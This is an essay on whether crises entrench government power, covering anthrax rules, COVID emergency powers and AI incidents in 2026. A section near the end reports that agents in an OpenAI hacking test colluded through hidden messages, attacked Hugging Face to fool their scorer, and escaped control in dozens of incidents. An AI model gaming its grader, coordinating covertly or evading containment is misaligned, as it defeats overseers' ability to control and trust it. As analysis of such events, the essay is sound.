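The government therefore paid for many more laboratories in response to an attack that had probably begun in one. This may have been justified, because the 2001 attacks had shown that the country was short of drugs, vaccines and people who could test samples, and researchers have to handle pathogens to develop drugs and vaccines against them. Screening also reduces the average risk from each person with access, but the total risk depends on how many people have access as well. If, to use invented figures, that number triples while screening halves the chance that each person will carry out an attack, the total risk rises by half.

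The early screening was poorly suited to detecting the kind of attacker the FBI later described. It mainly looked for criminal records, links to terrorism and other legal disqualifications, and Ivins kept his access under it for several years. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that his history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a security clearance. New rules in 2012 required laboratories to assess the reliability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep monitoring them for problems.

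The select-agent rules gave the government a list of who holds the pathogens they cover, which investigators did not have in 2001, and the power to shut down careless laboratories. The government suspended Texas A&M University's work with select agents in 2007 after the university failed to report an infection, and later fined it $1 million. No later attack is known to have used a pathogen from a registered American laboratory, but this is weak evidence that the rules work, because such attacks were extremely rare before the rules existed.

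The new laws also had drawbacks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010) compared publications about anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws with publications about a bacterium that the laws did not cover. Research on select agents became two to five times as expensive per paper, and researchers left the field more often. But the field grew, and more institutions worked together. Dias and colleagues had expected the rules to concentrate research in a few gatekeeper institutions, but found that they did not.

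More sites also meant more opportunities for accidents. In 2015 the Pentagon found that an Army facility in Utah had for years been sending out anthrax samples that its staff believed were dead. Some contained live spores, which had gone to at least 86 laboratories.

The anthrax case therefore supports only part of the path from a disaster to lasting control. A small attack led to a permanent licensing system, and emergency funding created organizations with an interest in getting more funding. But access spread instead of centralizing, and the agencies that run the system answer to Congress and the courts. There was also a partial retreat, in Higgs's terms, as the number of registered institutions had fallen to 291 by 2015.

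### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference is that anthrax is a physical substance. It sits in a freezer or flask at a known address that inspectors can visit, and growing and drying enough for an attack takes skill. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them perfectly in minutes and send them abroad.

Bacteria and model weights differ less in how they can be stolen. Because bacteria reproduce, a scientist needs to remove only a trace from a flask to grow as much as he wants, and an inventory would show nothing missing. A thief who copies weights also leaves the original in place. In both cases, defenders have to control who gets access, since they can't rely on an inventory to reveal a theft.

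After the anthrax letters, the FBI could collect samples from every laboratory known to hold the Ames strain because there were relatively few of them. Far more people can hold a copy of an AI model once its weights are public, and nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded one. A government that wanted an equivalent of the select-agent register would have to impose it before release, by licensing developers and banning publication of some weights. If it acted after a disaster involving an open model, it would have to search for copies on ordinary people's computers. Such searches could be far more intrusive than anything the US government imposed on biologists, and would probably still miss copies in other countries.

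AI also differs from anthrax research in who owns it. The flask belonged to the Army, and many of the laboratories that expanded after 2001 depended on federal grants, so the government could change their behaviour through its own orders and budgets. Private companies build the leading AI models and have large revenues of their own. They might resist controls more effectively than university biologists could, but they might also benefit from them. After the anthrax letters, the government paid anthrax experts to work on defences. After an AI disaster, it would probably turn to the leading developers for defensive tools and advice, and could end up protecting them from competition.

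Something like the growth in laboratories could also happen with AI. A government frightened by an AI-enabled attack might set up its own testing centres and defensive hacking teams. These could be useful, just as vaccine research is, but their staff would need access to models without the usual safeguards. Each new copy of the weights, and each new person who could use them, would be another possible source of a leak.

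The delay in the investigation may matter even more for AI. Congress had passed the select-agent law and created BioShield years before the FBI settled on Ivins. By then, Secretary of State Colin Powell had also used the letters in his case against Iraq, which had nothing to do with them. In February 2003, he reminded the United Nations Security Council how little anthrax it had taken to shut down the Senate. If someone used an open-weight model in an attack, investigators would learn little from the model about who was responsible, because anyone could have downloaded it. A government might well adopt emergency measures and decide whom to blame before it knew who had carried out the attack.

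## Which COVID-19 emergency powers lasted

Within a few weeks in early 2020, most of the world's governments took emergency measures against the same threat. The pandemic therefore allows a test of Higgs's ratchet across many countries, whereas the American response to 9/11 covers only one. Governments have since ended most of the visible measures, such as lockdowns and curfews. But Hungary's government cited a war instead of the virus to keep ruling by decree for four more years, and officials in Singapore and China used pandemic data or software for purposes unrelated to health.

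### How many governments held on

Page and DeBlock (2023), of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, report that 112 countries formally declared an emergency or something similar. *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, puts the figure at 59% of 166 countries, or about 98. By March 2022, 20% had kept their first emergency in force throughout, and another 44% had ended one and later declared another. These must be shares of the countries that declared an emergency, because together they exceed 59%. So about one in eight of the 166 countries still had its original emergency after roughly two years.

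Emergency declarations are a poor guide to abuse, however. International IDEA found that most of the countries where civil liberties declined furthest had not declared an emergency. Turkey's government relied on a 90-year-old public health law, took many measures of doubtful legality, and used the pandemic as an excuse to repress opponents. South Korea's government had a better reason for not declaring an emergency, because the country had already updated its infectious disease law after a smaller epidemic, the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS. The new powers lasted, and in 2020 officials used them to publish infected people's movements. The data were anonymous but sometimes detailed enough to identify someone. Many people were nevertheless glad that the government had these powers.

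The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, tried to count abuses directly. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) scored 144 countries from 0 to 1 for violations such as discrimination, restrictions on the media and emergency measures without a time limit. The average fell from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, and the number of countries with major violations fell by almost half:

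| Violations of democratic standards | Countries, second quarter of 2020 | Countries, second quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

This is encouraging, but V-Dem stopped collecting these data in June 2021, when many emergencies were still running. Kolvani and colleagues noted that many countries had measures with no declared end at the time. The index also detects abuse better than persistence, so a government that renewed a lawful power every six months for a decade might score quite well.

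A later review, *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* (Kneuer and Wurster, 2023), concluded that the pandemic made existing problems worse in some countries but had only a limited effect on the worldwide decline of democracy, which had begun years earlier.

### Powers that ended on schedule, or nearly

In May 2021, CNN's *European leaders seized more power during the pandemic* reported experts' fears that leaders would be reluctant to give up their new authority. Its first example was France, where Parliament was extending the state of emergency, but France ended its exceptional health regime on 1 August 2022. Portugal's parliament had renewed the state of emergency there only 15 days at a time, and eventually let it lapse.

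The British case is the best documented. The Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, and its temporary provisions had a two-year limit. Ministers ended 20 of them early, and most of the others expired on 24 March 2022, according to the UK Government (2022). One of the powers ministers gave up had let the authorities keep some fingerprints and DNA profiles for longer on national security grounds. Counter-terrorism police had told the UK Government that they did not need another extension. So security agencies sometimes give up a power, at least when a review forces them to say whether they still need it.

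Ministers extended five provisions beyond the deadline. According to the UK Government, other laws made four of them permanent. These four cover inquests and remote court hearings, so they are hardly security powers.

The expiry removed less authority than it seems to have, though. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no end date. In Scotland the Coronavirus Act did supply the lockdown power, and ministers there wanted to keep it. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus provisions extended* announced that the extended provisions would go into permanent legislation, and the Scottish Parliament passed that legislation in the summer of 2022. Scottish ministers now have a standing power they lacked in 2019. It mostly matches the power English ministers have had since 2008.

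The United States made two main emergency declarations. The national emergency that President Trump declared in March 2020 ended on 10 April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution that the White House had opposed. The public health emergency that the health department declared in January 2020 expired in May 2023.

Title 42, an American public health order, remained in force after its medical purpose had ended. Border agents used it to expel migrants more than 2.5 million times without letting them apply for asylum. The Biden administration tried to end the order in spring 2022, but a group of states that wanted it as a border policy sued, and a federal judge kept it in force. The court thus prolonged an emergency power that the executive was trying to give up, although people usually think of courts as a check on such powers. The order lasted until May 2023.

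Governments also closed most of their contact-tracing apps. The app for England and Wales shut down on 27 April 2023, and Germany's stopped issuing warnings three days later.

### Hungary's second emergency

On 11 March 2020, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a *state of danger*, a constitutional emergency in which ministers can override acts of Parliament by decree. It ended the emergency in June, declared a new one in November, and kept it after lifting most health restrictions around the start of 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, ministers began issuing decrees about the war, still using the pandemic as their formal legal basis.

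At the time, Hungary's constitution allowed a state of danger only for natural disasters and industrial accidents. In May 2022 Parliament, where Orbán's coalition had a two-thirds majority, added wars in neighbouring countries to the permitted grounds. The government declared a war emergency the same day and let the pandemic emergency end a week later. Horváth notes in *Government by Decree* (2026) that no other European country except Ukraine responded to the war with a constitutional emergency.

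Horváth, a legal scholar in Budapest, counted 1,081 emergency decrees between March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 455 departed from a total of 224 acts of Parliament. Ministers overrode the electricity act most often, 37 times, and the main health care act only nine times. More than 100 decrees had no visible connection with the pandemic or the war.

The government relied less on emergency decrees as each crisis eased. These made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic but less than a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. Ministers kept the power to issue them, however, and Higgs's thesis is about the authority a government holds, whether or not it uses it.

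Under rules in force from November 2022, a state of danger expired after 30 days unless Parliament authorized an extension of up to 180 days, with no limit on the number of extensions. The government asked for the maximum each time, and Horváth found that the official justifications repeated one another almost word for word. The Constitutional Court could in principle have intervened, but the governing majority had elected all its members. In February 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, complained that ministers could even take disputes away from the courts by decree.

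An election ended the arrangement. After the opposition party Tisza won in spring 2026, its leader, Péter Magyar, asked the outgoing government to prolong the emergency until the end of May. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that about 160 decrees were still in force and would otherwise have lapsed at once. The government refused. On 9 May, at its first sitting, the new Parliament voted to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law, by 190 to 6 according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The state of danger ended four days later.

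The surviving rules include a cap on fuel prices and a pause on loan repayments for some farmers. The new law labels some rules as transitional but gives no end date for the rest, according to Deloitte's *Emergency decrees what stays and what changes*. This is much like the partial retreat Higgs describes. Ministers lost the power to rule by decree, which was the more dangerous part, but many of the decrees remained law, and Parliament can repeal them.

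Magyar's government has also kept an older state of emergency in force. In 2016 Orbán's government declared a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which allows officials to push asylum seekers back across the border without considering their cases. It was due to end on 7 September 2026. The new government extended it to 31 December, saying it needed time to negotiate replacement legislation with the European Union, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). That fits Lührmann and Rooney's warning that an opposition that takes office may find its predecessor's powers useful.

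Greece made the same substitution on a smaller scale. During the pandemic, its government paid media outlets about €20 million for a public health campaign, and less than 1% went to outlets that supported the opposition. In April 2023, weeks before an election, the government paid out another €9 million, citing disruption from the war in Ukraine. The legal scholar Antonios Kouroutakis describes both payments in *The Pandemic's Comparative Impact on Constitutional Checks and Balances within the EU* (Kettemann and Böck, eds., 2023).

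### When police and officials reused the tools

Singapore's government introduced the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020 and promised to use the data only for tracing infections. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents were taking part, a minister told Parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. Officers had already done so in a murder case. The ordinary criminal procedure code gave them that power, and the minister in charge of the app admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise.

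After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that explicitly allowed police to use the contact-tracing data but restricted that use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Singapore wound the system down in early 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

Israel's government did the reverse and used a counter-terrorism tool for contact tracing. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, already collected phone location data throughout the country. In March 2020 the government ordered it to find people who had been near someone infected. The Supreme Court ruled in April that the programme could not continue without a law, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one in July. In March 2021 the Court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with human contact tracers. The government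 revived the programme when the Omicron variant appeared that November, then dropped it within about a week.

The Court's rulings therefore had a real effect, though the first led to a firmer legal basis for the tracking instead of ending it. The rulings did not affect the underlying database, which the Shin Bet had before the pandemic and kept afterwards.

The clearest abuse happened in China, where residents needed a green code on their phones to enter buildings or use public transport. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many found their codes had turned red, which meant they could be sent to quarantine. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, most of whom had not made the trip. The authorities punished five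 officials after an outcry on Chinese social media. No court was involved, and the depositors had no way to challenge a code before it took effect.

### Why some apps had nothing to give the police

TraceTogether and the German Corona-Warn-App both used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together. They differed in who could turn those records into names. The German app ran on software that Apple and Google had built to keep that information away from governments:

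1. Each phone broadcasts a random number, which changes every few minutes.
2. Nearby phones store the numbers they receive.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the keys that generated their own phone's numbers.
4. Every other phone downloads these keys and checks for a match in its own memory. If it finds one, it warns its owner.

The central server never receives data on who met whom. If police had seized it, they would have found random keys with no names or places attached. In Singapore, the health ministry could link the numbers a phone had recorded to other users' phone numbers, so police could demand the data and find out whom the phone's owner had been near.

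Germany also had Luca, a private app for checking in at restaurants. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who had fallen after leaving a restaurant. Luca encrypted its guest lists so that neither the restaurant nor the health office could read them alone. The health office gained access by pretending that there had been an infection, and the police obtained the details of 21 possible witnesses. German law already prohibited this use of the data but did not prevent it. The police could not have obtained a guest list from the Corona-Warn-App, because it did not have one.

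Designing an app this way has drawbacks. Health officials learned less about where people were catching the virus, and two American companies gained a say in how governments could respond to an epidemic. Britain first built an app that sent data to a central database, but Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth kept it from working reliably on iPhones, and ministers abandoned it in June 2020. In this case, the concentration of power in private companies limited state surveillance.

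A government that wanted to monitor AI users after a disaster would face a similar choice. If it made developers store every request under the user's name, the police could later search those records for evidence of any crime. The police would have far fewer records to search if developers kept only the requests that a filter had flagged as possible weapons work.

### What separated the outcomes

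Fixed end dates alone explain little about which powers lasted, because they were so common. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), which covers about 48 countries and territories, found that most emergency declarations expired automatically, as did a large majority of special COVID-19 laws. Portugal and Hungary both had deadlines, but Portugal's parliament debated each renewal, while Hungary's government could count on a two-thirds majority in parliament.

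Judicial review was unavailable in only six of the places in the Lex-Atlas data, including China, Ethiopia and Thailand, but its value depended on whether judges were independent and governments obeyed them. In Lesotho, the High Court ruled in April 2020 that the prime minister had shut down parliament illegally. Parliament resumed, and the country's V-Dem score improved from 0.4 to 0.1. El Salvador's courts ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions. He defied the rulings, and in May 2021 he had the judges purged.

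The regime a country had before the pandemic seems to matter most, since it affects whether deadlines and courts work at all. International IDEA likewise found that the governments that used the pandemic to consolidate power were already struggling to respect democratic rights. It is hard to tell which features of a regime matter, because countries with independent courts tend to have assertive parliaments and a free press too, and there are too few lasting cases to separate their effects. Even a democratic history was no guarantee against abuse, as Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding about unlawful emergencies in democracies suggests.

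The end of the lockdowns is also weaker evidence against Higgs than it may look, because they burdened almost everyone and benefited few organized groups, and his account predicts that such measures will end. Title 42, which had determined supporters and mostly burdened migrants who could not vote, lasted longer than the government wanted. A licensing system for AI models would be more like Title 42 than the lockdowns, because most people would never notice the burden and established developers might benefit.

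### Governments that ended up with less power

In parts of the United States, the pandemic left officials with weaker emergency powers than they had before it. By late 2021, more than half of states had passed laws limiting what governors or health officials could do. Some of these laws stopped local health departments from requiring masks or closing businesses, and others let legislators cancel emergency orders.

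Courts also ended some emergency powers. Michigan's governor had relied partly on a 1945 emergency law with no time limit, which the state's supreme court struck down in October 2020. In August 2021 the US Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions, holding that a 1944 public health law did not give the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention such broad authority. In both cases officials had used old statutes, as Roosevelt did when he closed the banks in 1933, but this time judges responded by taking the power away.

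These reversals support Posner and Vermeule's view that nothing in politics prevents emergency powers from being withdrawn. But they depended on legislators and judges who were willing to limit or overrule the executive, so they are weak evidence about a country like Hungary before 2026. Removing a power is also not always beneficial. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters changed the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The same limit would apply during an outbreak of a deadlier virus or an attack with an engineered one.

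## How governments and publics react to AI accidents and misuse

No government could have ignored 9/11 or COVID-19. The first serious AI disaster may be much smaller, perhaps a cyberattack that shuts several hospitals for a week, and the reaction would be harder to predict. Path one requires a government to take emergency powers. Many people who work on AI policy hope for a milder reaction. They expect a *warning shot*, an incident serious enough to draw attention to larger risks but short of a global catastrophe, to bring about rules that governments would otherwise put off. But a government might also do nothing, or decide that it needs more AI.

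### Four kinds of reaction

Governments can neglect a danger even after millions of deaths. They responded to COVID-19 on an enormous scale but neglected one possible cause of the next pandemic, *gain-of-function* research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious in order to study them. Some biosecurity experts worried about this research before COVID-19, and scientists still dispute whether the pandemic virus came from a laboratory. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for halting work on superhuman AI, argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world, though the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

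The Chernobyl disaster led to proportionate international rules. When a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive material drifted across Europe, but the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted to an accident only under Swedish pressure. No treaty specifically obliged it to warn its neighbours. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can request and provide help. The conventions addressed the failure to warn other countries and left governments free to run reactors. They did nothing about the reactor's design, however, so proportionate rules are not necessarily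 sufficient.

An overreaction can be too broad or have the wrong target. The United States responded to 9/11 partly by invading Iraq, whose government had not carried out the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow that government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. If Anyone Builds It suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence research that had nothing to do with the disaster. It would welcome that ban. Whether someone considers the ban an overreaction depends largely on what they already think of the risk.

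The fourth possibility is acceleration. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile, but a Soviet satellite passing overhead frightened them in a way those facts had not, even though it harmed nobody. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled from its level before Sputnik. An AI incident that American officials blamed on China could easily have a similar effect.

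A government can also combine these reactions, for instance by restricting public access to powerful models while speeding up its own work on them.

### What the reaction depends on

People judge a disaster partly by its size, but largely by how much it disrupts ordinary life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a technically impressive attack that few people outside the security field remember. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never touched the pipeline's controls. The company stopped pumping anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. American politicians also noticed this attack because it happened in the United States. People react less to harm that builds up slowly, because they get used to each new level.

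Whether an accident leads to an international rule also depends on where the harm falls. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation, and none of the harm crossed a border. It led to major reforms of American nuclear regulation but no treaty.

People also have to connect the disaster with AI. Investigators traced Chernobyl's fallout to its source, but they have never settled where COVID-19 came from, and an engineered virus would carry no sign of which software its maker had consulted. Cyberattacks are easier to link to AI. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, the speed of their code changes revealed that AI was writing the code.

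People may not turn against AI even if everyone agrees it was involved in a disaster. After an attack with an engineered virus, AI companies could promise faster vaccines, and after a wave of hacking they could argue that defenders need the same tools as the attackers. Both claims may be correct, and both would make the disaster a reason to invest more in AI.

Officials in a hurry tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available. This explains why the Chernobyl conventions were adopted so quickly, since the IAEA already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. It also helps explain Iraq. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has tried to provide such a proposal for AI accidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases in which their AI agents misbehave, and ideally to let independent researchers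 investigate the worst ones.

### Blaming an open-weight model or a company

Suppose attackers use a company's closed model to launch a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals. Investigators could start with the company, which may have records of the requests that a court can order it to hand over. But if the company stores only the conversations its filters flag, any part of the attack that the filters missed will be missing from the records too. The company can also withdraw or repair the model. A government would naturally respond by giving the company new duties, such as closer monitoring, prompt reporting of incidents or liability for damage. The same remedies would make sense if the company's own AI agents had attacked the hospitals by accident.

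Now suppose the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer could neither see their requests nor withdraw the model. The government can still pursue the attackers and help hospitals improve their defences. But to act on the model itself, it has only the powers in path one, such as bans and compulsory approval, which mostly affect people who had nothing to do with the attack. Monitoring, for example, might extend to anyone who rents enough computing power to run a large model.

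A disaster blamed on a closed model could also lead to centralization, if a government decided that private companies could not be trusted with such systems and took over the leading ones. But it could turn people against large developers and make open models more attractive. The political effect of an open-weight disaster is easier to predict, which is the main reason to expect path one to begin with an open release.

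Attribution of this kind can become political because a competent attacker may use several models, some open and some closed, and each side in the debate will then emphasize the kind it already distrusts. In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff expects terrorists and rogue states to try to use open models for weapons. He also warns that governments often expand their authority during periods of instability.

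### Why a warning may not help

Sceptics doubt that a warning shot would produce good policy, or any policy, and they can point to many incidents that officials mostly ignored. An August 2026 essay, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, begins its list in November 2025, when Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but Washington's largest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Even less attention went to the Mexican attack, which exposed hundreds of millions of records, and to a 1 July 2026 report on JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig considered the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out an entire ransomware attack.

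*If Anyone Builds It* describes the usual response to warning signs as a "collective shrug". Each incident is only slightly worse than the last, and developers can always find a reassuring explanation, such as that the incident happened in a contrived test.

A reaction based on the wrong lesson may be no better than no reaction. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, they might say that a more intelligent model would have detected the trick. The disaster would then speed up the work that sceptics consider most dangerous.

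Their deepest objection is that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop and learn from. Any warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people may not see what it implies about a stronger one. This argument is persuasive if AI passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. It is weaker if there is a long period when systems are capable enough to do alarming things but not to hide them. It also applies less to misuse, because the attackers in path one are people, and people with imperfect tools often fail. A botched attack with an open-weight model could be a very clear warning.

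### The argument that a crisis opens a window

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are more hopeful. Writing for the British policy institute Chatham House, they argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China each put national advantage first and private companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. A crisis could change this for a short time by making it more costly to do nothing. They do not claim that it would happen automatically. In their account, the outcome depends on four things:

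- **Framing.** People have to see the incident as a shared danger and not as one company's mistake.
- **Authority.** Someone has to be able to decide quickly, and others have to accept that they may.
- **Existing channels.** Institutions and legal powers have to be in place already, since a crisis rarely creates them.
- **Incentives.** Enough powerful actors have to gain from the reform for it to last after attention moves on.

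After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital, both of which still exist. Banks had failed in all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. The WannaCry malware attack of May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Britain then centralized its response to cyber crises, but little international governance followed because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared way to respond. During COVID-19, which did far more harm than either, countries mostly acted alone.

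These cases are counterexamples to the claim that warnings never work. They are weaker evidence about AI, which has no equivalent of the IAEA or the central banks. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose them to illustrate different kinds of response, so they cannot show how often a crisis leads to reform. They observe that authority becomes concentrated in a crisis, which lets officials get past the usual vetoes, and they describe this concentration as temporary. Higgs would object that some of it stays. The same crisis could lead to a useful treaty or to the emergency powers of path one, depending partly on which plans had been prepared.

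### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and given each AI agent a separate task in an isolated environment. Many tasks were impossible, because the test's designers had unintentionally included software flaws that nobody could exploit. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared system for installing software.

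Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report that METR published in August, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They were apparently less interested in stealing answers than in finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. No human had told them to do any of this. (The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, but it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.)

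Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were responsible. The direct harm was small. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It isolated the responsible model's weights, delayed some training and promised tighter restrictions on internet access. It also predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities, so an accident with a closed model became a reason to worry about open models too.

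Some early reactions fit the sceptics' expectations. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence.

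*What Makes a Warning Shot?* examines why officials took notice this time, though the danger was not new. One reason is that people find stories about rogue machines compelling. Another may be that OpenAI itself stressed how serious the incident was, whereas Anthropic had mentioned an earlier escape by one of its models deep in a 244-page document. If that is right, companies have considerable influence over which of their own accidents become warning shots.

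On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He had called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, after publicly disclosing only 27. California is relying on two old legal tools, a ban on unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company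 has found. That reply has some support, since Anthropic reviewed its records after the attack and found three similar but less serious incidents, and Meta disclosed one in August.

Apart from federal controls on the release of models, the lawsuit is the strongest official response so far. It is closest to the second kind of reaction, a proportionate rule, though a court has yet to decide whether to impose one. California is using laws that existed before the attack to seek changes at the company whose agents did the damage. The incident did little harm, but its cause was admitted and the defendant is within a court's jurisdiction. If someone had carried out the attack with an open-weight model, the attorney general might have had nobody to sue.

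### The autumn cyberattacks

The second test of 2026 involves human attackers. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had by then seen software companies fixing far more flaws than before, but no matching increase in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

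The attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, with AI agents doing much of the testing. The NCSC said in a statement that they combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (reported by Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorized access to models through a programming interface, so a ban on open-weight models would have removed only one of the attackers' two sources of models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on each.

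The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. This puts much of the blame on organizations that had neglected basic security. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) criticized "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. If old weaknesses are the main problem, better defences are a sensible response, and a new rule about AI models might add little. But the NCSC has given similar advice for years, and many organizations have not followed it.

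On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law. His main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI than to criminals using a cheap open model. The timing, however, suggests a reaction to the autumn's attacks.

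Britain has so far made a proportionate effort to improve defences but neglected the part open models played in the attacks, since neither the NCSC's advice nor the proposed compact restricts them. Neither test has produced the panic Scott Alexander predicts, but he was writing about a biological attack that kills people, and nothing of that kind has happened.

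## How governments tightened control over AI models in 2026

The American government began to control the release of AI models in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn cyberattacks. It was reacting to Anthropic's announcement that one of its closed models was exceptionally good at hacking. Over the next few months, officials forced two models offline, delayed a third, and wrote rules that they did not publish. Critics call the result *de facto licensing*, meaning that developers need government approval to release a model even though no law requires it. The administration says developers are cooperating voluntarily.

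### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, in April. The company released it only to chosen partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, though some outsiders gained access without permission.

Until then the Trump administration had mostly been removing restrictions on AI. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, and that May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw Biden's export controls on advanced AI. After Mythos, the White House's cyber office began planning for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Commerce also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

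A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review a model before its release. The Next Web calls the review mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days and made the review explicitly voluntary. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this procedure:

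1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
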